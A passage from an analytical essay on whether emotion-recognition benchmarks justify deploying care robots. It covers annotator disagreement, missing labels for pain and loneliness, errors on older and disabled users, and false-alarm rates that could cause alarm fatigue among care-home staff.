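Others doubt that "emotion" is a useful scientific category at all. The goal-directed theory explains most of what people call emotions through the same process that produces other behaviour, in which a person detects a gap between the situation and a goal and acts to close it. *Author Reply* (2026) responds to five commentaries on the theory in *Emotion Review*, several of which resist the conclusion that science should do without emotions. The question is still open, so a certificate should not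 depend on either answer. A certifier can ask the narrower question of whether a given set of labels records the differences that carers need to know about.

### Ten listeners and one remark

Suppose an old man's son has postponed a visit again, and the man says, "Well, he's busy, I suppose." Of ten people who listen to the recording, four label it frustrated, three sad and three neutral. They also rate its valence and activation from 1 to 5. Those who chose frustrated give it 2 for valence and 4 for activation, those who chose sad give it 2 for both, and those who chose neutral give it 3 for both.

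| Way of recording the answers | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | frustrated | six of the ten answers |
| Usual four-class IEMOCAP subset | clip discarded | everything |
| Distribution over labels | 40% frustrated, 30% sad, 30% neutral | how strong the emotion sounded |
| Average ratings | valence 2.3, activation 3.1 | the words, and the split over activation |

The subset has no class for frustration, but a robot in the man's room would still have to respond to him.

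The average ratings reflect that seven of the ten listeners thought he sounded unhappy, which the single label hides. But the average activation of 3.1 is close to the rating from the three who heard little emotion, and it hides that the other seven disagreed sharply about whether he was agitated or subdued. Reporting the spread of the ratings as well as the average would show that disagreement.

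The choice also affects which recogniser looks better. Suppose system A answers "frustrated" with 100% confidence, while system B gives 45% to sad, 40% to frustrated and 15% to neutral. A is right and B is wrong if they are scored against the most common label. If they are scored against the distribution of the listeners' labels, A misplaces 60% of its probability and B only 15%. B is also more useful to a carer, because it shows that the man may be sad.

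If listeners' labels for a recording split 40, 30 and 30 percent, everyone may have heard a mixture of emotions, or they may each have heard one clear emotion but disagreed about which. Researchers can tell these cases apart by letting each listener choose several labels.

### Learning from disagreement

In *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, Omidi and Hansen (2026) tested these options on the full nine-class version of MSP-Podcast. They trained the same network on single labels, on the distribution of listeners' main choices, and on a distribution that also gave some weight to secondary choices. Training on distributions brought the network's output much closer to the listeners' votes. On one test set, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, fell from 0.322 to 0.189. The macro F1 for picking the most popular label hardly changed, at 28.7% and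 29.2%.

Omidi and Hansen also sorted the clips by how much the listeners disagreed. The network trained on single labels had a macro F1 of 32.7% on the clearest clips and 14.5% on the most disputed. Training on distributions raised the score on the most disputed clips to 18.1% at best. Part of the difficulty is in the scoring, since it makes little sense to pick one correct emotion when listeners could not agree on one. Fear was among the more disputed emotions, so a robot's performance on fear would depend especially on how its maker handled disagreement.

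Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained an audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to output a probability for each emotion and rewarded it for matching the distribution of raters' votes. Their largest gains were on a task about the meaning of sentences. On podcasts, compared with training on majority labels, their method reduced the distance from the raters' votes only from 0.580 to 0.544 and raised accuracy from 48.8% to 49.6%.

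Training on majority labels raised the model's accuracy from 42.1% before training to 48.8%, but lowered its macro F1, which counts every emotion equally, from 0.266 to 0.233. The model had apparently got better at common emotions and worse at rare ones, which may be the ones that most need attention in a care home. Training on distributions instead raised macro F1 to 0.301.

Makers can keep annotators' disagreement in the training labels, instead of reducing it to a single emotion, and lose little accuracy. Chou also found that penalising a recogniser during training for predicting combinations of emotions that rarely occur together improved results, even when the test allowed only one label.

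### When speakers describe their own state

All these distributions describe what listeners perceived. To find out what is lost in the labelling itself, researchers need to start with a good account of the feeling and then reduce it to a label. Tanaka, Uehara and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Transcription in Conversation*, did this with 1,002 short typed conversations in Japanese. After each of the 10,020 messages, the writer described the emotion or intention behind it in their own words. Three other people then labelled each description as joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise, disgust or neutral, and could choose more than one label.

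These labellers had the writers' own descriptions of how they felt, but their agreement was still only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53 overall, 0.36 for sadness and 0.23 for disgust. Half of the descriptions ended up labelled neutral. Some of these were probably not emotional, since the writers could also describe an intention, such as wanting to explain something. But the results suggest that part of the disagreement in emotion corpora comes from the labels and would remain even with better access to people's feelings.

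The sorting also merged states a carer would want to distinguish. The words most typical of the sadness category included "lonely", "disappointed" and a Japanese word for painful or hard to bear. The fear category included both "worried" and "terrifying".

Only about 5.6% of the descriptions that received an emotion label received more than one, which favours single labels. Mixed feelings may be rarer from moment to moment than the critics suggest, at least in short typed messages. But requiring two of the three labellers to agree on each emotion would also have removed some mixtures.

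Tanaka and colleagues then asked language models to write the descriptions themselves. In one conversation, a driver recalls nearly hitting a cyclist who had no lights, and mentions relief and anger. The driver reported feeling happy at that point in the conversation because the other person understood. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, wrote about fear and anger instead. A smaller model trained on the dataset got it right, but overall its descriptions matched the writers' own poorly, with an F1 of about 14%. Newer models would probably do better. A robot that listens to reminiscences could easily make GPT-4.1's mistake and record a resident as frightened when she is enjoying the conversation.

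Free-text descriptions would suit care records, where staff already write notes such as "quiet at lunch, asked twice for her sister". But these descriptions are harder to score than labels, and fluent wording can make a poor guess look well founded.

### Pain, fear, confusion, loneliness and apathy

The table lists five states that matter in care, each with the most likely output from a recogniser limited to anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. The matches are judgements, and individual residents will differ.

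| State | Likely label | What a carer might do | Valence and activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | sad, angry or neutral | look for the cause, consider pain relief | unpleasant, activation varies |
| Fear | angry | reassure, remove what is frightening | unpleasant, high |
| Confusion | neutral or angry | explain, check for sudden illness | often unpleasant, varies |
| Loneliness | sad or neutral | arrange company | unpleasant, usually low |
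| Apathy | neutral | offer activity, tell the doctor | near the middle, low |

None of the five has its own label. Sadness comes closest to loneliness, but a carer who reads "sad" cannot tell whether to arrange a visit or check for a painful hip. "Angry" could be worse than no label if it leads staff to keep their distance from someone who is frightened. The robot would probably label apathy, a loss of interest and motivation common in dementia, as neutral, and staff might take weeks of neutral reports as a good sign.

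Some care robots have longer lists of emotional states, such as Kangbao's 13. A longer list is an improvement if the robot can tell the states apart, but a four-class score on IEMOCAP is no evidence that it can. Even IEMOCAP's full set of labels doesn't include loneliness, confusion, apathy or pain, and too few of its clips show fear to be much help in testing for it.

More labels would not solve the problem for loneliness and apathy, because one clip cannot show either. A lonely man may laugh at a joke, and an apathetic woman may sound like a contented one for four seconds. The signs are spread over weeks, for example in how rarely someone starts a conversation. Jung and colleagues' depression model, which used counts of conversations and regular meals, covered a more suitable period than any test on single turns.

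### What ratings repair

Valence and activation ratings avoid the problem of missing labels, because every state has some position on the two scales. A recogniser can report that someone seems unhappy and agitated even when no emotion label fits. These ratings may be enough for a robot that only adjusts its volume or suggests a quieter activity.

States as different as fear, anger and severe pain can have almost the same valence and activation ratings. Adding dominance, the third scale that IEMOCAP's raters used, may separate fear from anger, since frightened people seem weaker, but it would not reliably separate fear from pain. A carer who receives "valence 1.5, activation 4" knows that something is wrong but has to go and find out what, which is reasonable provided that somebody does go.

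Using ratings also doesn't change the case for premise 3, because the resident's own ratings can differ from those of people listening to her, as they probably would for the woman with the painful hip.

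## Older, ill and disabled users in real care settings

Premise 5 is that a care robot's users and setting resemble the speakers and studio in the recordings. People who live with care robots are mostly old and often ill, and their rooms are noisier and darker than a laboratory. These differences matter to a certifier if they change the recogniser's output. The most useful tests therefore compare its errors across groups of people or across rooms.

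### Ageing voices and faces

Age changes several cues that recognisers use. Older people tend to speak more slowly, with longer pauses, and their voices can become breathy or shaky. Women's voices usually get deeper, while men's may rise in late old age. Low pitch and long pauses are also signs of sadness, so a recogniser trained on younger adults could plausibly label a contented old woman "sad". It could also mistake a tremor in her voice for fear.

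Skin sags and folds with age, and the corners of the mouth may turn down at rest. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, measured how much this affects software by testing five open-source recognisers on photographs of 171 adults, each posing five emotions and a neutral face. All five were 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points.

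The errors depended on the training data. Two of the recognisers were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs. They correctly labelled about 93% of the young neutral faces but only 31% of the older ones, and they labelled 62% of the older neutral faces sad or angry. The other three, trained on another collection called RAF-DB, did better on older neutral faces but missed much of the older people's fear, disgust and anger. Two robots with the same overall loss of accuracy could therefore make opposite errors, with one reporting distress that isn't there and the other missing fear.

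A resting face is what a robot will see most of the time. Suppose a resident looks neutral in 80% of the moments that a robot judges, happy in 15%, and sad or angry in 5%. Even if the robot never misread the happy, sad and angry moments, an error rate of 62% on the neutral ones would give

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.62 × 0.80) ≈ 9%

as the positive predictive value of its "sad" and "angry" reports. About ten out of eleven would be false alarms.

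Wang's photographs were posed in a studio, so the rate could differ in conversation. López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025), in *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, found the same kind of mistake in people who were not posing. They applied recognisers trained on AffectNet to videos of 78 people aged 65 and over talking to a virtual coach about leisure and food. The software often labelled faces "sad" when human annotators had labelled them neutral, and it usually labelled pensive faces sad or neutral. The study had no younger group for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether age was the cause.

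Wrinkles explain at most part of the drop in accuracy on older people. Wang's classifier that received only the positions of points on the face, with no information about skin, still lost 8.3 points on older people. Some researchers blame weaker facial muscles, but people made far fewer of the recognisers' largest errors on the same photographs, so most of those errors were avoidable. When Wang retrained only the last layer of each network on photographs of 36 older people, its accuracy on other older people was 6 to 14 points higher than after the same retraining on young people. The gap between age groups shrank to about 4 points or less.

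This helps makers, since retraining one layer takes little compute. But nobody in the photographs was over 80, and the Hyodol users Jung and colleagues studied had an average age of 80.6.

### Tests on older speakers

*ElderReact* (2019) introduced a corpus of 1,323 video clips of 46 older people reacting to material chosen to provoke emotion. Human annotators labelled the clips for six emotions and valence. Models trained on another age group did not generalise well to these people. Their reactions are closer to ordinary life than the acted expressions in IEMOCAP, and the corpus has more than four times as many people.

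In *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge*, Schuller, Batliner and colleagues (2020) set a public competition to classify the activation and valence of older people's spontaneous spoken stories as low, medium or high. *Embedded Emotions* (2020), which describes one of the entries, reports that the organisers' best baselines had an unweighted accuracy of 50.4% for activation and 49.2% for valence on the development data, which entrants used to tune their systems. Guessing would give 33.3%. The entry reached 55.0% for activation and 49.1% for valence.

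These scores are low, but they do not show that age is to blame, because the competition had no matching test on younger speakers. Each set also had only 87 recordings, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, even if every recording came from a different person. *Applying Speech Tempo-Derived Features, BoAW and Fisher Vectors to Detect Elderly Emotion* (2020), which describes another entry, doubts that so small a corpus can measure performance reliably. A maker could not use this corpus to certify a robot, and could hardly use it to choose between two recognisers.

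Speech recognition errors are a further problem for robots that infer emotion from what very old users say. *WildElder* (2025), which presents a corpus of older people's Chinese speech, tested a recogniser already adapted to such speakers. The recogniser got about 10.4% of characters wrong for women and 16.9% for men. Its error rate was fairly stable between the ages of 70 and 85, then rose markedly, and was highest from 90 to 95. In Chinese, "it hurts" and "it doesn't hurt" can differ by a single character, so one wrong character could reverse what a resident said about her pain.

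Sentiment software may also work much better for some residents than for others. López Camuñas and colleagues ran a Spanish program, built for social media posts, on accurate transcripts of the virtual-coach conversations. Its labels matched the human labels between 25% and 80% of the time, depending on the speaker, and it often classified negative remarks as neutral. An average over all 78 people would not show that the program was nearly useless for a few of them.

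### Parkinson's disease, stroke, dementia and autism

Illness and disability can make expression a less reliable sign of feeling than age does. The table lists the mistakes that seem most likely, judging from the symptoms and the cues recognisers use. A maker would have to test for each one, because people with the same diagnosis differ greatly.

| Condition | What may change | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
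| Parkinson's disease | little facial movement, quiet and flat speech | "neutral" or "sad" for someone who is happy |
| Stroke | weakness on one side of the face, slurred speech, crying without sadness | "sad", or "contempt" for a lopsided smile |
| Dementia | apathy, lost words, unfinished sentences | "neutral" for someone who is upset |
| Autism | sparse expression, or unusual timing and tone | "neutral" for someone with strong feelings |

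In Parkinson's disease, the muscles of the face and voice move less, so a man can be delighted by his granddaughter's visit and hardly show it. Doctors and relatives can mistake this for depression, and a recogniser that associates flat speech with sadness would probably mislabel him as sad. Depression is common in Parkinson's disease, so the label would sometimes be right, but the face and voice are poor evidence for it. How much emotion they show can also change within a day as medication takes effect and wears off.

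A stroke can weaken one side of the face. Some recognisers, including the one used by López Camuñas and colleagues, have a label for contempt, and the textbook sign of contempt is a lip corner raised on one side. A woman who smiles with the working half of her mouth shows the same sign. Some people also cry or laugh after a stroke without feeling sad or amused. Human observers would mislabel them too, so for them premises 3 and 5 both fail.

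Researchers have tested how well software analyses the faces of people with dementia, but usually not how well it recognises their emotions. Many face recognisers start by locating points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and a mistake at this step can make all the later steps unreliable. *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations* (Taati, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) studied this step in older adults and found that it worked less well on people with cognitive impairment. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to seven methods, using pictures of 44 cognitively healthy older adults and 42 people with dementia in long-term care, taken while they lay still and while a physiotherapist moved them to find out what hurt.

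A method was counted as successful on a picture if its average error was within 5% of the size of the face. Averaged over the seven methods, the success rate was 80% for the healthy group and 64% for the group with dementia. The difference was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and brows. The statistical tests treated 688 pictures of 86 people as if they were independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are, but a gap of 16 points is large.

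Asgarian and colleagues then retrained several of the methods, in some cases on pictures of other people from the same study. Results improved for both groups, but the gap between them remained. Wang's remedy for age may therefore not work for dementia. The methods are seven years old, and newer ones probably locate the points better. These figures are therefore a reason to test a current robot on people with dementia, but they can't be used to estimate how well it would do.

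For people with dementia, the most likely recognition error comes from missing cues. Someone who can no longer find the word "frightened" may say "no, no, the thing" in a level voice, and a classifier that receives only the transcript has almost no evidence of fear.

Autistic people may show expressions less often or with different timing, and their voices may be flat or unusually melodic. Non-autistic people often misread these signs, and a recogniser trained on their labels will learn to misread them too. An autistic man overwhelmed by noise may go quiet and still, which most systems would record as neutral.

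*The INTERSPEECH 2018 computational paralinguistics challenge* included a task in which entrants had to recognise four emotions in the speech of disabled people, so makers have a precedent for testing emotion recognition with this group.

### Microphones, televisions and light

Each actor in IEMOCAP had a studio microphone, but a care robot picks up its user's voice from wherever it is standing. Sound that travels directly from a speaker's mouth drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a resident's voice is 18 decibels quieter at 4 metres than at half a metre. A television beside the robot stays just as loud, and turning up the robot's microphone amplifies the television too.

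Loudness is a cue to emotion, so a robot may classify a woman as subdued when she has only moved farther from its microphones. The robot's motors are closer to the microphones than she is, and they are loudest when it moves, for example to face her. Several microphones can help a robot pick out sound from one direction, but it still has to identify the speaker. Otherwise it may attribute an argument in a soap opera, or a roommate's crying, to its user.

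*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of home as "extreme" environments for robots, with changing light, clutter that blocks the view, and noise that makes speech recognition less reliable. The chapter also explains why conditions vary so much between homes. This variation matters to a certifier because a test in one tidy show flat would cover very few of those conditions.

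Small changes in how a camera frames a face can matter more than the person's age. Wang's main test cropped each photograph tightly around the face. With a wider margin, the three RAF-DB recognisers lost 26 to 44 points on young faces, and two stopped recognising happiness altogether. The AffectNet recognisers changed by only about 5 points. A maker can fix this problem once it knows about it, but a benchmark with well-framed faces would never reveal it.

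### Two studies with older adults in Heidelberg

The researchers on two 2026 studies, four of whom worked on both, made opposite decisions about automatic emotion readings. For *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a robot guide 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path in a hospital. Two cameras filmed their faces so that software could identify their emotions afterwards. The light was uneven, the distance to the cameras kept changing, and the participants looked down as they walked. The software often labelled frames wrongly, and trying other programs did not help, so the researchers discarded the emotion data.

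They were right to do so, and their experience is informative because the conditions were fairly favourable: the participants were healthy and fit, the path was clear, and the researchers had placed the cameras specifically to film faces. Frail residents who use walking frames have even more reason to look down at their feet.

In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) used automatic emotion readings as an outcome. Each of their 35 participants, aged 70 or over, sat and talked to a small humanoid robot and to a human stranger. A program classified their facial expressions into seven emotions. It detected happiness for more than half of the conversation in 14 participants when they talked to the robot and in 13 when they talked to the human. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the participants accepted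 the robot as a valid conversation partner.

Seated people who face a camera are much easier to analyse than people walking past one, which may justify the different decisions. But when Yamamoto and colleagues reviewed their videos, they found that the program often reported sadness or disgust when someone was concentrating on a question. They therefore treated these readings as probable signs of mental effort, but still counted "happy" readings as evidence of positive feeling. If the negative labels are unreliable, the positive ones need checking too, because people may smile out of politeness. In the questionnaire, most participants called the robot friendly, but few wanted its attention.

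Some of these errors matter less when a study compares two conversation partners. If the program mistakes concentration for sadness equally often in both conversations, the mistakes largely cancel out. But the study was too small to show that the two partners were equivalent. With about 33 usable recordings for each, it could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. A care robot also has no second conversation to compare with, so if it wrongly records that a resident was sad at breakfast, the error goes straight into her file.

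### How people talk to machines

IEMOCAP's actors spoke to each other, and a resident may express herself differently to a robot. The children in the FAU Aibo recordings, for instance, often spoke to the robot emphatically or as people speak to pets. An older person whose robot has misheard her may repeat herself slowly and loudly, which a recogniser could misclassify as anger.

López Camuñas and colleagues compared the virtual-coach conversations with interviews a human held with 16 other older people. When their software classified a speaker's face as sad, it classified the speaker's words as negative in less than 10% of cases in the virtual-coach conversations, compared with 28.4% in the human interviews. People may be more guarded or polite with a machine. But the difference may have little to do with the machine, because the two groups also discussed different topics and the human interviewer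 asked some questions meant to provoke mild emotion.

Yamamoto and colleagues' design was better for this purpose because the same people talked to both the robot and the human partner. They smiled about as often at each, which suggests that talking to a robot does not suppress smiling, at least in a first meeting. The human partner was a stranger, so the study is weaker evidence about feelings that people show only to someone they trust. Hidden operators helped to run the robot and the virtual coach, and a robot working alone would probably misunderstand people more often.

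The smiles may be weak evidence of happiness. In the virtual-coach conversations, human annotators judged the speaker's words positive 34.0% of the time when the software detected a smile and 33.3% when it did not. López Camuñas and colleagues suggest that many of the smiles were courtesies. A robot that treated them as signs of happiness would overestimate how well its users were doing, especially the most polite residents.

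### Adapting to one user

A maker can reply that a robot could adapt to its user after training. Over months with one person, it could learn that her face droops at rest and that her voice always shakes. This is the best argument against relying on results from people who are new to the system, including most of the results above.

Wang's classifier that used only facial points compared each expression with the same person's neutral face. After training on young people, it recognised 75.9% of older people's expressions, only 2.9 points fewer than after training on older people. The ordinary recognisers lost 6 to 14 points in the equivalent comparison. Their task was different and included recognising neutral faces, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that knowing someone's neutral face removes much of the difficulty that age causes.

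Learning a person's baseline requires no emotion labels, but it requires knowing when she is in her ordinary state. Many people meet a care robot soon after a bereavement or a move into a home. If a woman is miserable for her first four weeks, the robot may learn misery as her normal state and report an improvement only when she cheers up. A baseline also goes out of date as Parkinson's disease or dementia progresses. The robot could then mistake the illness for a change of mood or, if it updates the baseline, miss a depression that develops slowly.

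To learn what a particular user's anxiety looks like, the robot needs labelled examples. Its own guesses are the easiest labels to get, but they are also the worst. A robot that classifies a user's resting face as sad would train on thousands of neutral moments labelled "sad" and become more confident in the mistake.

The resident's own answers are much better, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose a robot asks her twice a day how she feels, as Hyodol does, and one time in ten she says she is anxious. After four weeks it has 56 answers, including about six examples of anxiety. At that rate, it would take about 300 days to collect 60 examples, the number of clips per emotion that *M4SER* used for further training. The robot would also learn any misreporting in her answers. If she always says she is fine when her hip hurts, it will learn to label her pained voice as "fine".

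Carers could label some of the emotions they observe, particularly in residents who can no longer say how they feel, using scales like those staff already use for pain. But carers are busy, and they are absent for most of the hours when the robot would be useful.

A maker who relies on adaptation could test it by letting the robot adapt to each of several residents for four weeks and then stopping its learning. Over the next four weeks, the maker would compare the robot with an unadapted copy, using residents' answers or carers' observations withheld from both. The maker should report the results for each resident separately, because a robot that adapts well to eight people and badly to two could still have a good average.

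## From a detected emotion to a robot's action, and how to test that step

Even a robot that has had months to adapt to its user will sometimes mistake her concentration for sadness or fail to notice her fear. Premise 6 is that such errors are tolerable given what the robot does as a result. Whether that is true depends on the action and how often the robot takes it wrongly, neither of which an accuracy score measures.

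### Six actions and what their errors cost

The table orders six possible actions by how much harm a mistake is likely to do. The order is a judgement and will have exceptions. For example, a clumsy suggestion could hurt a grieving man more than an unnecessary visit would.

| Action | If the robot wrongly detects distress | If it misses distress |
|---|---|---|
| Change its tone of voice | one oddly gentle remark | one oddly cheerful remark |
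| Suggest an activity | a suggestion she can decline | no attempt to comfort her |
| Ask how she feels | a needless question | nobody asks |
| Alert a carer | a wasted visit, less attention to later alarms | nobody comes |
| Write to a care record | a false history of distress | a false history of calm |
| Influence medication | side effects from a drug she does not need | untreated pain or depression |

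Suppose a robot's detector catches 75% of the turns in which a resident is distressed and wrongly flags 10% of the others. This is probably good enough for choosing the robot's tone of voice, because a gentle voice rarely bothers someone who is fine.

It is not good enough for a care record. Over 1,000 turns, a woman who is distressed in 20 of them would get about 113 distress entries, 15 correct and 98 false. A woman who is never distressed would get about 100. If the second woman's shaky voice raised her rate of false flags from 10% to 12%, she would get 120 and appear more distressed than the first. A doctor who used these entries to decide which woman needed an antidepressant could easily treat the wrong one.

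In *The course of neuropsychiatric symptoms in nursing home residents*, residents who took antipsychotics or sedatives had higher recorded symptom scores at the same time. This does not show that the scores led to the prescriptions, since severe symptoms would raise both. But doctors do prescribe for recorded distress, so false entries could plausibly affect prescriptions. A sedative can also make a resident quieter without making her less unhappy, and if the robot then recorded her as "neutral", the drug would seem to have worked.

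Errors in the mildest actions can also damage trust and rapport. In *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, 133 people watched videos of a robot whose empathic responses were accurate, neutral or inaccurate, and they trusted it less when its response did not fit the user's state. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes a similar problem with a humanoid robot. Older adults considered it a good listener and generally stayed engaged, but its occasional emotional mismatches disrupted the rapport. A maker can limit this damage by choosing remarks that suit several moods.

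Even a correct alert can harm a resident, because it may tell staff something she wanted to keep private. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that most residents wanted a robot to recognise when they felt like talking, but this doesn't mean they would consent to having their emotions reported to staff. Consent may also be hard to obtain. In *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, staff struggled to make residents fully aware of what monitoring involved. One occupational therapist explained to residents that a location system would give them more independence, but they believed they could already go wherever they liked. Emotion monitoring is harder to explain than location tracking. A robot could give residents some control by asking them before it tells anyone, except in an emergency, and by letting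 them correct what it has recorded.

### Fifteen true alarms and 98 false ones

The same detector's results for 1,000 turns, 20 of them with real distress, look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Not distressed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 15/113, or about 13%. The detector's weighted accuracy is 89.7%, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as right about 90% of the time, although a program that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time.

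A test set with balanced classes hides the problem. With 500 distressed turns and 500 others, the same detector would raise 375 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 88% of its alarms would be correct. It would still catch 75% of distress and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, and its unweighted accuracy would still be 82.5%. The table shows how the percentage of correct alarms depends on the share of distressed cases.

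| Source of the share | Share distressed | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 turns above | 2% | 13% |
| Sad clips in the usual IEMOCAP subset | 20% | 65% |
| Discomfort in filmed personal care | 37.5% | 82% |
| Balanced test with two classes | 50% | 88% |

The figure for personal care comes from *Nurturing Attentiveness*, a study that filmed people with advanced dementia as carers helped them with such tasks. Those in care homes showed discomfort in 37.5% of the five-minute sections and anxiety in 8.3%. An alarm during care could therefore be much more reliable than the same alarm during a quiet afternoon, though a carer already in the room has less need of it.

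Makers also have to match the rate to the unit that the robot judges. In *Daily Monitoring of Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms of Dementia in Residential Care*, staff recorded agitation or aggression on 37.3% of days for eight residents. Someone who is agitated on a third of days may still be calm in nearly every turn. A robot that judges 100 turns a day will raise about ten false alarms on a day when nothing is wrong, so a daily summary that reported any flagged turn as "distressed today" would report distress practically every day.

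The 1,000 turns could be one day's talk from ten residents. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* describes a nursing home where each nursing assistant looks after 8 to 13 people. The robots would send that assistant and the colleagues on later shifts 113 alarms a day, in addition to the existing alerts from call lights and bed alarms. Many of those existing alerts already go off at once when residents wake in the morning, and staff helping one resident often cannot leave to answer another.

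When most alarms are unimportant, hospital staff may disable, silence or ignore them. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes this behaviour and cites studies in which 80 to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. In a survey cited in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue could lead to this behaviour, and 81% blamed an excess of false alarms. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that only 5 to 13% of monitor alarms in intensive care lead to a clinical response. Intensive care is louder and busier than a care home, so these figures can't be used to predict how many of a robot's alarms staff would ignore. But a detector with a positive predictive value of 13% would be at the top of the range that has caused trouble in hospitals.

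A maker could reply that 13% precision is acceptable when a visit takes little staff time and distress is serious. The detector prompts 98 needless visits and 15 useful ones, or about 6.5 needless visits for each episode found, and a home might accept that for a resident at risk of suicide. I think this is a good reply as long as staff keep responding to the alarms. If they began ignoring half of them, they would reach only seven or eight of the 20 distressed turns. If the home had also cut its rounds because it had the robot, some of the other residents in distress would see nobody.

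Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more distress. The detector's false-flag rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.5% for half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 75% of distress. If errors were independent, waiting for two flagged turns in a row would come close, with a false-flag rate of 1% and detection of 56%. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a robot that mistakes a woman's resting face for sadness is likely to do so again a few seconds later.

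### Asking the resident

A robot without an emotion recogniser can still ask residents how they feel. The resident then decides what to disclose, and an answer such as "my hip hurts" gives a carer more information than an emotion label does. *Let's make up a story* describes a storytelling robot whose human operator repeated a prompt when an older participant seemed confused. The researchers suggest that a robot working alone could ask follow-up questions to check that people have understood.

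Screening questionnaires also produce false alarms. The Thai version of the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, correctly identifies 84% of people with depression and 77% of people without it. *The Prevalence of Low Handgrip Strength and Its Predictors* gives its positive predictive value as only 21%, which means that 79% of positive results are false alarms. Together these figures imply that about 7% of the people tested had depression. This low base rate increases the share of positive results that are false, as it did for the detector.

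Residents' answers can also differ from staff assessments. *Measuring depression in nursing home residents with the MDS and GDS* found no correlation between the two among 704 residents of nine Massachusetts nursing homes. Staff-based scores suggested more depression among residents with cognitive impairment, while self-reports suggested more among those with better cognition. Many self-reports were also incomplete, so asking residents cannot be the only method.

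A robot could combine the two by asking a question whenever it detects distress and alerting a carer only if the answer confirms it. Suppose that residents admit their distress in 10 of the 15 turns the detector flagged correctly, and report some unhappiness in 5 of the 98 it flagged wrongly. The robot would then send 15 alerts, 10 of them correct, and the positive predictive value would rise from 13% to 67%. But it would act on only 10 of the 20 distressed turns instead of 15. The five it lost would come from residents who say they are fine when they are not, the people for whom a detector would be most useful. The robot would also question each of the ten residents about 11 times a day, which most would find tiresome.

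So a detector has to do better than a robot that simply asks twice a day, as Hyodol does, and that is a much harder test than beating random guessing.

### Trials of robots that respond to emotion

*Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults* (Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Ryan, a companion robot with an animated face, with ten residents of a senior community in Colorado. They were 77 years old on average and had signs of depression and suspected or diagnosed early dementia. Each had three sessions with a version of Ryan that responded to their emotions and three with a version that did not. Half started with the responsive version.

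Participants rated their mood before and after each session. The median rose from 7 to 9 out of 10 over all the sessions, and mood improved with both versions. People said slightly more to the responsive version, with 4.11 words per answer compared with 3.71. But the unresponsive version also lacked facial expressions, so people may have talked more because Ryan smiled at them. Several mentioned the smile in interviews. The trial therefore cannot show that detecting emotion helped.

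Ryan's software averaged a score for the user's face with one for the user's words. When a 91-year-old man said "I had fun", his words scored +0.75 and his face −0.37, so the average was mildly positive at +0.19. A robot that used only his face would have offered him sympathy.

In *Continual Learning for Affective Robotics* (Churamani, Axelsson and colleagues, 2022), the humanoid robot Pepper led 20 people from a university through exercises about gratitude and recent accomplishments. Five worked with a scripted version, nine with a version that had a standard face recogniser, and six with a version whose recogniser adapted to them during the session. Participants rated both versions with a recogniser as better than the scripted one at understanding how they felt.

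The scripted version, however, gave no sympathetic replies. Since people were talking about happy events, a robot that always answered "That sounds great, I'm happy for you" might have scored just as well. Comparing the two responsive versions comes closer to isolating the effect of detection, because both chose from the same replies. People found the adaptive version nicer and more pleasant, but it had learned from the standard recogniser's labels, and nobody checked whether it was more accurate about what people felt.

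Hong and colleagues' test of a delivery robot has a similar problem. The robot's fixed apology was "Apologies for the delay; here are your items", while its adapted apologies were usually longer and warmer. Most participants preferred the adapted version, and one found the repeated apology "very disrespectful". But they may have liked the extra warmth regardless of what emotion the robot had inferred. They did not clearly trust the robot more when it adapted its apology, and most of the loss of trust seemed to come from the failed delivery itself.

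People may also draw conclusions about the robot's mind. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), people who met an emotionally adaptive robot attributed more emotions to it than those who met a more static version. A resident who believes that a robot feels for her may also expect it to notice when she is unwell, and so not tell anyone.

In other experiments, a person does some of the robot's work. *Affective Robotics For Wellbeing* (2023) reviewed 24 studies and found that a researcher controlled the robot in six and that the robot was only partly autonomous in another nine. If a hidden person detects that someone is upset, the experiment can show that detection is useful, but not that software can do it.

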